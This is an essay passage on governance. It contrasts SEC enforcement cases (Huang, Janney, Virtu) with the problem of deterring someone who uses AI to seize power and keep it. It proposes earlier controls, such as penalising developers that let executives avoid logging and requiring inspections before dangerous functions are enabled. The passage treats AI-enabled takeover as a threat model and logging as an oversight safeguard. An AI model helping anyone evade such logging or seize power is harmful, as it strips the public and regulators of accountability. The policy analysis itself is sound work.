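Even good enforcement often comes after the harm. In 2016, a court ordered Huang to pay $13.5 million, according to the SEC (2016). He had to give up $4.4 million, pay interest, and pay a penalty of twice the $4.4 million.

Such a penalty can deter someone who cares only about money. If he is caught, he loses his profit plus twice that amount, so on average the crime is profitable only if his chance of being caught is below one in three. The threat of prison makes it even less attractive. The authorities can also arrest someone years after the crime. Huang fled to China in 2015, days after Capital One fired him, but they arrested him when he landed in San Francisco eight years later.

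Punishment for a seizure of power could not wait eight years, because a plotter who succeeded could control the police and the courts. He might go to prison if he failed, and a harsher penalty would make failure worse for him, but it would not change what happened if he won. Forethought warns that such a leader could use AI to stay in power indefinitely, so there might never be a trial. Even if there were, no payment would restore the government he had overthrown.

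Finance does have some tools that work earlier. The SEC acted against Janney and Virtu without proving that anyone had misused confidential information, and a regulator could take the same approach to a developer that let its executives avoid logging. The regulator could also require the developer to pass an inspection before turning on the few functions that could help someone seize power. Inspections would slow some research, and the inspectors would need to understand the model well enough to know what to look for.

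Most misuse will probably look more like what Ruth did on Saturday than like a coup. Her employer could dismiss her and recover the $80,000. That would be a reasonable penalty for her, though useless against a chief executive who had taken over the government.
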